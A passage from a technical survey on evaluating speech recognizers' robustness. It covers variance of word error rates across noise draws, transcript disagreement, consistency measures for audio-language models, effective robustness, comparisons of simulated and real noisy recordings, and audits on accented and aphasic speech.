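The size of the noise collection also affects how many different recordings the draws include. The main text names MS-SNSD as the source of the everyday noise, but the appendix names ESC-50. The later conference paper lists 51 test recordings for MS-SNSD and 2,000 recordings for ESC-50. Thirty random picks from 51, with repeats allowed, would include only about 23 different recordings on average.

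A possible explanation for the split between recognizers is that variance tends to grow with the mean WER. The preprint's stability results can be set beside the WERs implied by the conference paper's LibriSpeech results, which are averages over SNRs from 30 to 0 dB:

| Recognizer | WER, everyday noise | WER, white noise | Ratio | More stable in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-large | 11.1% | 11.2% | 1.0 | White |
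| DeepSpeech | 41.3% | 44.0% | 1.1 | White |
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 1.3 | Everyday |
| Whisper tiny, English-only | 15.0% | 20.4% | 1.4 | Everyday |
| wav2vec2-large, robust | 12.8% | 17.7% | 1.4 | Everyday |
| wav2vec2-large, self-trained | 11.0% | 18.9% | 1.7 | White |
| wav2vec2-base | 22.6% | 40.1% | 1.8 | Everyday |

In every row but that of the self-trained wav2vec2 model, recognizers that made clearly more errors in white noise were also less stable in it, and those with similar error rates across noises were more stable in white noise. This pattern suggests that much of the difference in WERV reflects how hard each noise was, but seven recognizers are too few to confirm this, and the two editions used different noise levels.

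It doesn't explain everything. Whisper tiny had the third-highest WER of the seven in everyday noise, yet the second-lowest WERV.

### What the variance leaves out

A program that always outputs nothing has a variance of zero, which is the best possible score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reproduce a less artificial example from a table-reasoning benchmark for language models. The benchmark's robustness score is one minus the average gap between a model's best and worst scores on versions of the same question, so a question that the model fails in every version counts as perfectly stable. On one dataset, the smallest Llama 3.1 model had the highest robustness score of the 14 models (0.63) but an accuracy of 4%. The most accurate model had a robustness score of 0.59 and an accuracy of 47%.

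Variance also misses changes in the words when the number of errors stays the same. Take the reference "turn off the gas now":

| | Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | turn on the gas now | 1 | 20% |
| Second draw | turn off the grass now | 1 | 20% |

The variance is zero, but the transcripts differ in two words out of five, and one of them reverses the command.

The link with mean WER follows from the arithmetic of chance. If a word is wrong in a share p of the draws, it contributes p × (1 − p) to the variance of the error count, provided that the words vary independently. Words that are always right or always wrong contribute nothing. Here are three invented recognizers, each with a mean WER of 10% on 1,000 words:

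| Pattern of errors | Standard deviation of WER |
|---|---|
| The same 100 words are always wrong | 0 |
| 200 words are each wrong half the time | 0.7 points |
| All 1,000 words are each wrong a tenth of the time | 0.9 points |

WERV is useful here because noisy WER alone can't distinguish the three. Comparisons between recognizers with different mean WERs are harder to interpret. If every word is equally likely to be wrong, raising the mean WER from 5% to 20% multiplies the variance by 3.4. The variance peaks at a WER of 50% and then falls, so a recognizer that gets nearly everything wrong also looks stable.

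One remedy is to divide the observed variance by the variance that would arise if every word had the same chance of error. The three recognizers then score 0, 0.56 and 1. A score above 1 would mean that errors come in bursts, as when a recognizer occasionally skips a whole sentence or starts repeating a phrase.

### Are 30 draws enough?

A variance estimated from 30 draws is itself uncertain. If the WERs follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true variance runs from 0.63 to 1.81 times the estimate. An F-test can compare the variances of two recognizers if their draws are independent. With 30 draws each, the larger variance must be about 2.1 times the smaller to be significant at the usual 5% level, so if one recognizer's WERV is 1.8 times another's, the difference could be due to chance. A ratio of 1.5 would need about 95 draws per recognizer to reach significance.

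The threshold applies to the pooled reading, in which each recognizer has only 30 WERs. An average of 2,620 variances depends much less on the particular noise drawn, although it still depends on which speakers are in the test. Pooled WERs should be roughly normally distributed unless a few transcripts are extremely long, in which case the true margins are wider.

Ranks can therefore exaggerate small differences. Whisper tiny moves from second place to second-last among seven recognizers, which is a large change, but Shah and colleagues don't report margins of error for WERV, so adjacent recognizers in the ranking may not really differ.

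A tester should also check that the noise caused the variation. Some recognizers make random choices when they generate text, so the same file may give two different transcripts. The numerical format used in a recognizer's calculations can also matter. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) tested recognizers with three such formats. One recognizer had a WER of 2.87% on clean LibriSpeech with a 32-bit format and 5.75% with the 16-bit format BF16, though most of the others barely changed. Transcribing the same noisy file several times, with the numerical format the product will use, would show how much the transcripts vary when the noise stays the same.

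### Comparing the transcripts directly

Transcript disagreement counts the one-word changes between two outputs for the same utterance, just as WER counts them between an output and the reference. The two gas commands differ by two such changes, a disagreement of 40%.

For more than two outputs, Pizarro and colleagues average over all pairs:

Average disagreement = sum of the disagreements of all pairs / [K × (K − 1) / 2]

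Thirty draws give 435 pairs. Pizarro and colleagues apply the formula to outputs from different numerical formats to detect audio that an attacker has altered, but it works equally well for different draws of noise. Their clean results also include a small example of transcripts changing while the reported WER stayed the same. One recognizer had a WER of 2.80% in two formats, but the share of utterances with at least one error was 31.49% in one and 31.56% in the other, a difference of two utterances out of 2,620.

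Two outputs with 10 and 12 errors must differ by at least 2 words and can differ by at most 22. WERV uses only the error counts, so it doesn't show where in that range the actual difference falls.

Disagreement needs no reference transcript, so testers can compute it on recordings that nobody has transcribed. They do have to choose a divisor. Pizarro and colleagues use WER, which treats one of the two outputs as the reference. If a five-word output matches a two-word output except for three extra words, the result is 150% or 60%, depending on which output is the reference. Dividing by the length of the longer output gives the same result either way. Testers also need to standardise the text, because formatting differences would otherwise count as instability.

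Like the flip rate, disagreement is zero for a recognizer that always makes the same mistake, so it is best reported beside the noisy WER.

A tester can also count the words that turn from right to wrong. The tester aligns the clean and noisy outputs with the reference, then calculates the share of words recognized correctly in quiet that the recognizer got wrong in noise. This differs from accuracy retention, in which gains offset losses. If a recognizer gets 95 of 100 words right in quiet and 90 in noise, it may have lost five words, or lost ten and gained five others. Accuracy retention is 94.7% either way, but the share of words lost is 5.3% in the first case and 10.5% in the second. The measure requires a reference transcript and does not count inserted words.

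For safety-critical commands, the worst draw may matter more than the average. The tester takes the highest WER among the K copies of each utterance and averages these maxima over the test set. The highest of the K pooled WERs would reveal little, because pooling removes most of the variation. Every recognizer needs the same number of draws, since more draws give more chances of a bad result. A failure that happens in 1% of draws has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws and about a 95% chance in 300.

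### Consistency in audio-language models

Audio-language models take sound as input and answer questions about it. Because their answers to multiple-choice questions are single labels, researchers can measure stability much as Hendrycks and Dietterich did. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, use two measures:

- The consistency rate takes every pair of versions of a question, finds the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer, and averages over the questions.
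- The correctness rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version.

López and colleagues kept the audio fixed and changed the text of the questions. In one test they presented the four options in all 24 possible orders. These are the results on MMSU, a set of about 5,000 questions about speech:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over the orders | Consistency rate | Correctness rate |
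|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62.5% | 0.3 points | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 60.8% | 0.4 points | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Kimi-Audio | 58.5% | 0.6 points | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 41.2% | 1.2 points | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Qwen2.5-Omni's results are a real-data example of this problem with pooled WERV. Its accuracy varied the least of the four models, but two of its answers to the same question differed 37% of the time, which ties it for the lowest consistency rate. Its average accuracy hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

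The correctness rate doesn't reward consistent failure, but it depends on the number of versions. If a model has an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly, its correctness rate is 48% with 7 versions and 8% with 24. López and colleagues used 24 option orders but only 7 wordings of each question, so their correctness rates for the two tests aren't directly comparable. The equivalent for speech recognition would be the share of utterances that a recognizer transcribes perfectly in all K noisy copies. That would be very strict for long utterances, so the share of words transcribed correctly in every copy would be more informative.

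Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, changed the sound as well. They generated spoken questions in English, Chinese and Korean with different accents and with male and female voices, and reversed the order of the options. Each question had up to 28 versions. They used three measures of stability for nine models:

- Entropy is 0 if a model gives the same answer to every version and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over the four options.
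- The average pairwise entropy shift (APES) is the average difference in entropy between conditions, such as male and female voices.
- Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

Wei and colleagues found moderate to substantial agreement, with a kappa of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, when only the accent or the speaker's gender changed. Language and option order had larger effects. In a further test with cloned voices, varying speech speed from 0.75 to 1.25 times normal shifted entropy more than varying loudness from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. Two models were more stable across languages, accents and genders when they transcribed the question before answering it. This is consistent with transcription removing vocal details that would otherwise affect the answer.

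APES has the same weakness as a comparison of error counts. If a model always answers A to the female voice and B to the male voice, its entropy is zero for both, so its APES is zero too. The finding about speed and loudness concerns how scattered the answers were and doesn't establish how many changed.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction, making stable answers look unstable, because it depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose a model gives the same answer to 27 of 28 versions of a question, and the tester compares the versions in 14 pairs. Thirteen pairs (92.9%) agree, but the agreement expected by chance is 93.1%, so kappa is slightly negative. Wei and colleagues compute kappa for each question and report negative values for option order in every model. Yet reversing the options lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by at most 6.75 points. Reporting the share of matching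 answers would help readers judge how serious the instability was.

Neither study repeated a test with new random noise, so their findings don't show how stable speech recognizers are. Their measures are still useful models for speech, especially the consistency rate. Transcript disagreement extends that rate from single answers to whole sentences.

### The end of WERV in Speech Robust Bench

Shah and colleagues left WERV and the repeated draws out of the 2025 conference paper and gave no reason there. They appear to have already dropped WERV in the December 2024 revision of the preprint. The amount of computation may have played a part, since 30 copies of LibriSpeech's 5.4 hours come to 162 hours of audio for one kind of noise at one SNR.

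As a result, the 2025 rankings don't measure output stability. Whisper large-v2's first place in English, for example, doesn't show that it gives the same transcript each time. The benchmark's only stability results date from March 2024 and cover older recognizers at one noise level.

Researchers could learn something about output stability from the audio already published. Shah and colleagues made a noisy version of the test set from each of four noise collections, so every LibriSpeech utterance has four copies at the same SNR. Transcribing these copies would give six pairs of outputs per utterance. Disagreement within the pairs would reflect both differences in the kind of noise and random variation, and separating the two would require new draws from a single collection.

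## Recordings from real conditions

Recordings from real meetings, kitchens and phone calls directly measure how well a recognizer works in those settings, provided that the speakers and microphones resemble the user's. They can't show which feature of the recording caused the errors, whereas artificial noise lets a tester change one thing at a time. The two kinds of test identify the same recognizers as clearly weak, but they often give different results for which of the strong ones is best.

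### Meetings, dinner parties and accents

Besides perturbed speech, *Speech Robust Bench* includes real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and accented speech. The meetings come from the AMI collection and the dinner parties from CHiME-6. In both, a lapel microphone and a room microphone recorded the same conversations. The accented speech consists of 640 clean clips from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection. About a quarter of the speakers have South Asian accents, another quarter have British accents, and none have American accents.

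Shah and colleagues report WERDs for these recordings, so each WER in the table below is the WERD plus the recognizer's WER on clean LibriSpeech. For Whisper large-v2 on dinner-party recordings from lapel microphones, the sum is 25.5%, the same as the dinner-party figure that Radford and colleagues published in 2022.

| Recognizer | Perturbed audiobooks | Accents | Meetings, lapel | Meetings, room | Dinner, lapel | Dinner, room |
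|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1b | 5.6% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 37.5% | 28.9% | 57.5% |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1b | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.6% | 33.6% | 28.7% | 55.4% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 19.8% | 33.2% | 25.5% | 52.5% |
| Canary-1b | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 30.5% | 57.3% |
| Whisper medium | 9.9% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 26.7% | 54.5% |
| wav2vec2-large, self-trained | 14.4% | 15.3% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 53.8% | 83.4% |
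| mms-1b | 25.5% | 33.5% | 70.6% | 86.6% | 114.2% | 142.1% |
| Whisper base | 25.7% | 15.9% | 25.0% | 45.4% | 41.4% | 89.3% |

The five recognizers with the lowest WERs on perturbed audiobooks also have the five lowest in every other column, but their order changes. For example, the larger Parakeet RNN-T model ranks first on perturbed audiobooks but fifth on room-microphone recordings of both meetings and dinner parties.

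Models with similar averages on perturbed speech can also differ widely in real settings. Whisper base and mms-1b have almost the same average on perturbed audiobooks, but mms-1b's WER on the real recordings is 1.6 to 2.8 times that of Whisper base. Much of Whisper base's poor average comes from audio processing, which matters less for speech recorded at a dinner table.

In at least one case, subtracting clean error made results on perturbed speech a worse predictor of results on real recordings. On perturbed audiobooks, mms-1b has a smaller WERD than the self-trained wav2vec2 model but a higher WER. On all five sets of real recordings, mms-1b has both the higher WER and the larger WERD. With a room microphone in meetings, for example, its WERD is 71.2 points and wav2vec2's is 50.6.

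### What changes besides the noise

A WERD measured against audiobooks also includes the effects of different speakers, vocabulary and style. Comparing the paired microphones helps to separate these from the effect of distance. Whisper large-v2's WER rises by 15.9 points from audiobooks to the lapel recordings of meetings, and by another 13.4 points from the lapel to the room microphone. More than half of its WERD for distant speech in meetings was therefore already present in the lapel recordings. For dinner parties, the two increases are 21.6 and 27.0 points. The first increase still includes some effect of noise, especially at dinner parties. In the revised preprint, the rescaled DNSMOS score, for which higher means worse sound, is 78.1 for lapel recordings of dinner parties and 35.8 for those of meetings.

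The second step is a fairer test of whether artificial perturbation predicts real harm, because the speakers and words stay the same. In meetings, the prediction works well. The two larger Whisper models lost the least both to artificial room acoustics on LibriSpeech and to distance in meetings. Across the nine recognizers in the benchmark's main English table, the rank correlation between the two losses is about 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

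At dinner parties the same correlation is about −0.3. The five strongest recognizers all lost between 26.7 and 28.6 points, so there was little difference between them to predict. Some weaker ones had few correct words left to lose. Wav2vec2-large, for instance, already had a WER of 64.7% with the lapel microphone.

A new benchmark of Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, shows how much the choice of clean reference can matter. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, had eight people read scripted customer-service dialogues in a studio. The team then imitated phone networks by filtering and compressing the sound, adding noise and cutting out short pieces. They give two figures for the effect of the worst imitation, a poor 2G connection, on the same recognizer:

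| Clean reference | Clean WER | WER on simulated 2G | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate collection of read speech | 23% | 79% | 243% |
| The same studio recordings | 40.6% | 79.4% | 95.6% |

The abstract uses the first figure, but only the second measures the effect of the phone channel alone. Of the 56-point rise from the read speech, about 17 points come from the change of recordings and 39 from the simulated connection.

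Two recognizers in the benchmark also swapped rank between the clean studio recordings and a simulated 4G voice call. On the studio recordings, OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual recognizer, had a lower WER than the specialised Amharic one, 31.6% against 40.6%. On the simulated call, its WER was 84.3% and the Amharic recognizer's was 49.3%. The speakers and words were the same, so the simulated channel must have caused the change.

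It is unknown whether real calls would cause it too. Marilign and colleagues designed the distortions after studying recordings from Ethio Telecom, the national phone company, but couldn't release the recordings because they contain names, phone numbers and account details. They acknowledge that the lack of public call recordings limits validation. They also cut the WER on simulated 2G from 79.4% to 60.7% by training on more data and adding the simulated distortions to a tenth of it. Some of that gain may be specific to the simulation, because the training and test data contain the same kinds of distortion.

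### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness for image recognition in 2020. For speech, it is a recognizer's predicted WER on new recordings minus its actual WER, so a positive result means that the recognizer did better than expected. The prediction is based on the recognizer's WER on a reference set and the usual relation between WER on that set and WER on the new recordings.

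Suppose the fitted line is noisy WER = 4 + 1.5 × clean WER, with both rates in percent. Recognizer A has a clean WER of 2%, so its predicted noisy WER is 7%. Its actual noisy WER is 8%, so its effective robustness is −1 point. Recognizer B has a clean WER of 10%, which gives a predicted noisy WER of 19%. Its actual noisy WER is 18%, so its effective robustness is +1 point.

WERD, the error ratio and accuracy retention also imply a predicted noisy WER, but they fix the form of the prediction in advance. Effective robustness instead uses whatever line or curve fits the other recognizers' results.

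Comparing two recognizers with the same clean WER removes the need to predict noisy WER from clean WER. Any line or curve would give the same prediction for both, so the difference between their actual noisy WERs is also the difference in their effective robustness. Dividing noisy WER by clean WER is meant to make recognizers with different clean WERs comparable, but it works only if noisy WER grows in proportion to clean WER.

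*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the 2022 Whisper paper, applied effective robustness to speech, with LibriSpeech as the reference and 12 other datasets as the new recordings. Its main example compares Whisper large-v2 with wav2vec 2.0, a pair matched on LibriSpeech performance. Across the other test sets, the average WER was 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0. Whisper's relative reduction in errors, calculated for each set and then averaged, was 55.2%.

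Noise was only part of that difference. In AMI meetings, Whisper already led by 20 points with headset microphones, with a WER of 16.9% against 37.0% for wav2vec 2.0. With a distant microphone, the gap grew to 31 points (36.4% against 67.6%). On LibriSpeech's harder test set, which also consists of audiobooks, Whisper led by only one point (5.2% against 6.2%).

The two models were also less evenly matched than their shared clean WER of 2.7% suggests, because wav2vec 2.0 had trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper had not. A recognizer trained on material like the reference set gets a low clean WER, which raises the performance expected of it on other recordings. The comparison is still good evidence for Radford and colleagues' main point, that training on varied audio helps recognizers cope with new material.

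Later projects kept effective robustness but added other measures. *Distil-Whisper* (2023), which describes a smaller and faster version of Whisper, reports effective robustness alongside a plain average over all datasets, and separately tests LibriSpeech with added noise. *OLMoASR* (2025), which describes a family of recognizers with public training data, calls effective robustness insufficient on its own. Its models had higher WERs than LibriSpeech-trained ones on clean LibriSpeech but did significantly better on meetings, dinner parties, Common Voice and CORAAL, another speech dataset.

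*OLMoASR* therefore adds relative robustness, the difference in WER on the new recordings between a model with some improvement and one without it. Effective robustness, like the own-clean scores, can improve when a model gets worse on clean speech. If recognizer A's clean WER rose to 4% and its WER in noise stayed the same, its effective robustness would rise from −1 to +2 points, but its relative robustness would be zero. Relative robustness shows what a particular training set contributes only if the two models are alike in everything else.

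*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) instead measures how much new recordings differ from the reference, using a statistical distance between LibriSpeech and collections such as court hearings and meetings. For several versions of Whisper, the WERD from LibriSpeech rose almost linearly with that distance, which makes the distance useful for predicting problems with a new source of audio. But it combines all the differences between the recordings into one number, so it can't separate the effect of a noisy room from that of an unfamiliar vocabulary.

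### Simulated and real versions of the same speech

The most direct way to test a simulation is to record the same people saying the same sentences in a difficult place and in a quiet one, then simulate the difficult conditions on the quiet recordings. The organisers of the CHiME-3 challenge did this for noise. *On the Relevance of Auditory-Based Gabor Features for Deep Learning* (2017) describes how 12 American speakers read newspaper sentences into a tablet with six microphones, first in an isolated booth and then on public transport, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning* (2018) explains that the organisers made the simulated version by combining clean speech with an estimate of how each place altered sound, then adding background noise recorded there separately. The test set has 1,320 real utterances and 1,320 simulated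 ones.

Developers have since tried many improvements on this data and on that of its successor, CHiME-4. Three of them had different effects on real and simulated noise:

| Change | WER, real noise | WER, simulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| CHiME-3: a different way of describing the sound to the recognizer | 14.0% → 12.0% | 9.7% → 10.0% |
| CHiME-3: a neural network that removes reverberation | 14.0% → 13.4% | 9.7% → 13.3% |
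| CHiME-4: extra information about the acoustic surroundings | 11.68% → 10.29% | 11.98% → 12.03% |

The CHiME-3 results come from *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) and the CHiME-4 results from *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021). A developer who had only the simulated test would have rejected all three changes, although each one reduced errors in real noise. The simulation was still useful for identifying the best of the eight CHiME-3 systems in the first paper, which had the lowest WER on both versions, 11.7% and 9.3%.

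In the CHiME-4 case, the original recognizer had nearly the same WER on the simulated and real tests, so they looked interchangeable at first. A simulation can therefore be about as difficult as reality on average and still misrepresent the effect of an improvement. Part of the reason may be that people speak differently over noise, which mixing speech with noise can't reproduce. Real surroundings may also contain cues that simulated ones lack, so a system that uses information about its surroundings would benefit only on the real test.

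The mismatch also affects training. *On monoaural speech enhancement for automatic recognition of real noisy speech* (2022) tests programs that clean up noisy audio before recognition. When the team added about three hours of real noisy recordings to the training data, WER on real CHiME-3 speech fell from 21.2% to 17.2%.

Simulated reverberation has a better record. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) reports a test in an Italian research project's apartment, where four speakers read 272 sentences from different positions. The same people read the same sentences in a studio, and the researchers measured how sound travelled from each position to the microphones. With one of the recognizers, the results were:

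| Microphones | WER, real | WER, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One distant microphone | 39.8% | 41.1% |
| Several microphones, signals combined | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| The best microphone for each sentence, chosen in hindsight | 28.0% | 29.2% |

The simulation was slightly too hard each time, but it predicted the benefit of each change well. Combining the signals removed 14.8% of the errors in real speech and 15.1% in simulated speech. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) found similar improvements of about 12% and 13% with a neural network. These tests had few speakers and little noise, and the researchers measured the room at the exact positions where people had stood, which is not done for most simulations.

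Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, tested whether a computer model of a room can replace acoustic measurements of it. They recorded 15 people in a chamber without echoes and combined their speech with the acoustics of an office, using 44 measured room responses in one version and calculated responses in the other. The office had bare brick walls in one set-up, furniture in another and sound-absorbing panels in a third. Across 15 leading recognizers, the average WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the calculated ones.

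Individual recognizers' measured WERs ranged from 2.5 points below their simulated WERs to 2.8 points above. These differences are small compared with the 25-point gap between the best recognizer (20.0% measured WER) and the worst (45.0%), but they can reverse the ranking of two recognizers with similar scores. Two recognizers with the same simulated WER could differ by up to 5.3 points in measured WER.

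The "measured" version is also partly artificial, because nobody spoke in the office. The test checks the calculated acoustics of one room but not how people talk across it. It also provides little evidence of how realistic the simulated noise is in the other test conditions. Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, the public page for these tests, shows results for measured, simulated, noisy and moving-talker conditions, but the ranking score averages only close-microphone speech and three levels of simulated noise. Treble sells acoustic simulation and synthetic audio, according to Speech Technology's *Treble Technologies and Hugging Face Benchmark ASR Models*, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that simulation is good enough. An independent test in several rooms would be valuable.

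The same study gives a clearer example of matching than the Whisper comparison. On close-microphone speech, the 15 recognizers had WERs between 3.8% and 5.4%. For the same speakers and sentences in simulated rooms at low SNR, their WERs ranged from 28.4% to 57.0%. The small differences in clean WER can't plausibly explain a range of nearly 29 points, and neither can vocabulary or accent. Saini and colleagues also simulated people walking while they talked, which most artificial tests leave out. This raised WER by 1.3 to 2.7 points on average, depending on the SNR.

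*Mega-ASR* (2026) introduces an English and Mandarin test set of 3,500 synthetic and 1,500 real clips, with both types covering the same seven kinds of acoustic difficulty. Researchers could use it to check whether recognizers rank similarly on real and synthetic versions of each difficulty. But the real clips come from the internet and 16 participants, so a difference in WER between the two versions could also reflect different speakers and sentences.

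### The same damage to different speech

Most perturbation tests start from people reading aloud. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, applied the same artificial damage to read sentences and to spontaneous conversation. Their benchmark, WildASR, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For English, the average WERDs of seven recognizers were:

| Damage | Read speech (clean WER 4.1%) | Conversation (clean WER 19.9%) |
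|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 5.3 points | 12.0 points |
| Distant microphone | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| Landline phone compression | 6.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Older mobile phone compression | 1.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Noise inserted between stretches of speech | 2.5 points | 67.7 points |
| Clipping (flattened loud peaks) | 11.5 points | 10.7 points |

Short bursts of noise between phrases did by far the most damage in conversation but hardly mattered in read speech, where the distant microphone and clipping were the main problems. Each burst lasted only 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, and each utterance contained three or five of them. With these bursts, WER in conversation averaged 87.6% over seven recognizers. That average may depend heavily on one or two recognizers that invented text, but a developer who tested only read speech would still have missed the failure. The bursts added about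 120 points to the character error rate in Japanese and Korean conversation, but only 10 in Chinese.

Average WER also understated growing instability. As Tay and colleagues increased the reverberation, the overall WER of the recognizer Qwen2-Audio rose gradually, but the WER of its worst tenth of utterances rose faster. They suggest using the reverberation level at which the WER of this worst tenth starts to rise steeply as a limit for safe use. Recognizers built on language models can also be unstable when their instructions are reworded. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten paraphrases of the same request to transcribe. The standard deviation of its error rate was at most 0.6 points on the English recordings of children, older adults and accented speakers, but 46.1 points on Chinese children's speech.

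The benchmark's acoustic damage is simulated, but all the voices are real. To test why that matters, Tay and colleagues used a speech generator to produce child-like voices reading the transcripts of real recordings of English-speaking children. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The words were identical, so vocabulary can't explain the gap. Tay and colleagues noticed that the generator had copied features such as pitch but not the children's hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. Differences in recording quality may also have contributed.

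## Audits of recognizers in use and of the benchmarks

An audit tests recognizers on the speech of a particular group or on a particular task, and examines the errors as well as counting them. Recent audits mostly support WER as a guide to which recognizer will serve a user best, but they have also uncovered serious failures that barely change WER. Researchers have also audited the benchmarks, and found that some recognizers get a lower clean WER by reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts.

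### Wrong words and wrong answers

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested recognizers for a voice assistant at NatWest, a British bank. Ninety people read out questions from a pool of 200, about matters such as their spending at a particular shop, and the team kept 2,919 recordings. The speakers divide fairly evenly into Scottish, Southern English, other British and non-British accents. Everyone spoke in quiet surroundings, and the team added disturbances afterwards:

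| Condition | Average WER | WERD | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% | – | – |
| Reverberation | 9.8% | 3.8 points | 1.6 |
| Added noise | 11.8% | 5.8 points | 2.0 |
| Telephone line | 12.9% | 6.9 points | 2.2 |
| Competing speech | 20.0% | 14.0 points | 3.3 |
| Device, compression and faint voice combined | 28.6% | 22.6 points | 4.8 |

The assistant passes each transcript to a large language model, which turns the question into a structured request with five fields, such as the time period. Haq and colleagues counted a request as successful only if all five fields were right. Across 11 set-ups of recognizers, average WER and success rate had a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would mean that success falls in a straight line as WER rises. The success rate was 73.7% for the set-up with the lowest WER (11.1%) and 64.6% for the one with the highest (20.0%), a drop of roughly one percentage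 point for each point of WER.

WER would therefore have been a good guide for choosing this assistant's recognizer. The exact correlation is uncertain because the 11 set-ups come from only four recognizer families. Even if the set-ups were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.75 to −0.98.

The correlation was −0.29 for Scottish speakers and between −0.87 and −0.98 for the other three groups. Most of the difference comes from one set-up, a version of the recognizer Qwen3-ASR that processes speech in one-second chunks. Its WER was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. A single outlier can have this effect when there are so few set-ups, and the interval for the Scottish correlation is wide, from −0.76 to +0.37, so the weak correlation doesn't show that WER is useless for Scottish speech.

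It does show that WER can mislead when one recognizer makes a different kind of error from the rest. With loud competing speech, the chunked set-up had a WER of 49.8%, yet 67% of its requests succeeded. Most of its errors were extra filler words, and it kept the words that mattered. It kept "groceries" 86.8% of the time, while Whisper turbo, which had a lower WER, kept it 76.3% of the time.

A single substitution can do more harm than a transcript that is mostly wrong. Some recognizers turned "sixty" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about 60 days of spending got a confident answer for 16 or 6 days. In another recording, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" became "Hi Monte Santesco last year", a WER of 78%, but the assistant gave no answer and the customer could ask again.

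Even on clean recordings, 21.9% of requests were wrong, most often in the time period. Only 43.3% of transcriptions reproduced the phrase "last quarter" word for word. The language model may have caused some of the failed requests, since it can also make errors on a perfect transcript.

Alsayegh and Masood found that replacing WER with an automatic score of how much meaning a transcript preserves added little on dysarthric speech. WER and their main meaning score had a rank correlation of −0.95, and only 23 of the 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50% kept a high meaning score. Checking the few words a task depends on, as Haq and colleagues did, looks more informative than a second general score.

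### Differences within a group

In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They used 4,342 stretches of interview speech from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 from 216 people without it, and collected the transcripts in October 2023. Every service's WER was 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. Microsoft's WER was 17% with aphasia and 9% without, and Rev AI's was 12% and 6%. The gap was therefore 8 points for Microsoft and 6 for Rev AI, but both services had about twice the WER for speakers with aphasia.

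Aphasia makes text standardisation harder, because people with it often restart words and phrases. One speaker's sentence, which contained many repetitions and an "um", becomes "He wanted to, they were having a ball" when fully cleaned. Mei and colleagues scored each service against five versions of the reference, from a verbatim transcript to this fully cleaned one. The choice of version changed a service's average WER by at most 2 points, but Whisper went from significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning to significantly worse with extensive cleaning. This is surprising, because Amazon's service kept the fillers and word fragments that most others removed, and it suggests that the effect of a cleaning rule is hard to predict without trying it.

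No single version of the reference transcript is correct for every purpose. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about which version they preferred chose the fully cleaned text, which they felt best matched what they meant. But a therapist tracking someone's recovery might need a transcript that keeps every repetition.

The average for aphasia also covers very different speakers:

| Group | Speakers | Average WER over six services |
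|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic aphasia (mild, fluent) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction aphasia | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's aphasia | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global aphasia (most severe) | 12 | 30.5% |

Whisper ranked third of the six services on anomic aphasia and last on global aphasia. The global aphasia group had only 12 speakers, so Whisper's exact rank there is uncertain, but an overall ranking would be a poor guide for someone with severe aphasia.

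Mei and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of several factors on WER. With age, education, pauses and other factors held constant, aphasia added 6.6 points. An extra ten percentage points of silence in a recording added about 2 points, and background noise added almost nothing. The noise result is weak evidence, because the team approximated noise by the recording's total energy, which includes the speech.

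Average WER can hide just as much variation within a single level of severity. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests on severe dysarthria, every service had an average WER above 51%. Pooled across services, 9.9% of the transcripts were perfect and 27.8% reached the 100% cap. For a user, the services would sometimes work and often fail completely, which an average WER of about 60% does not show.

### Invented text

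A hallucination is text in a transcript that corresponds to nothing in the sound. It differs from a mishearing, such as "cap" for "cat", which at least resembles what the person said. WER gives both the same weight, as in this invented sentence from a medical appointment:

| | Text | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | I took the tablets on Monday and felt much better by the end of the week | – | – |
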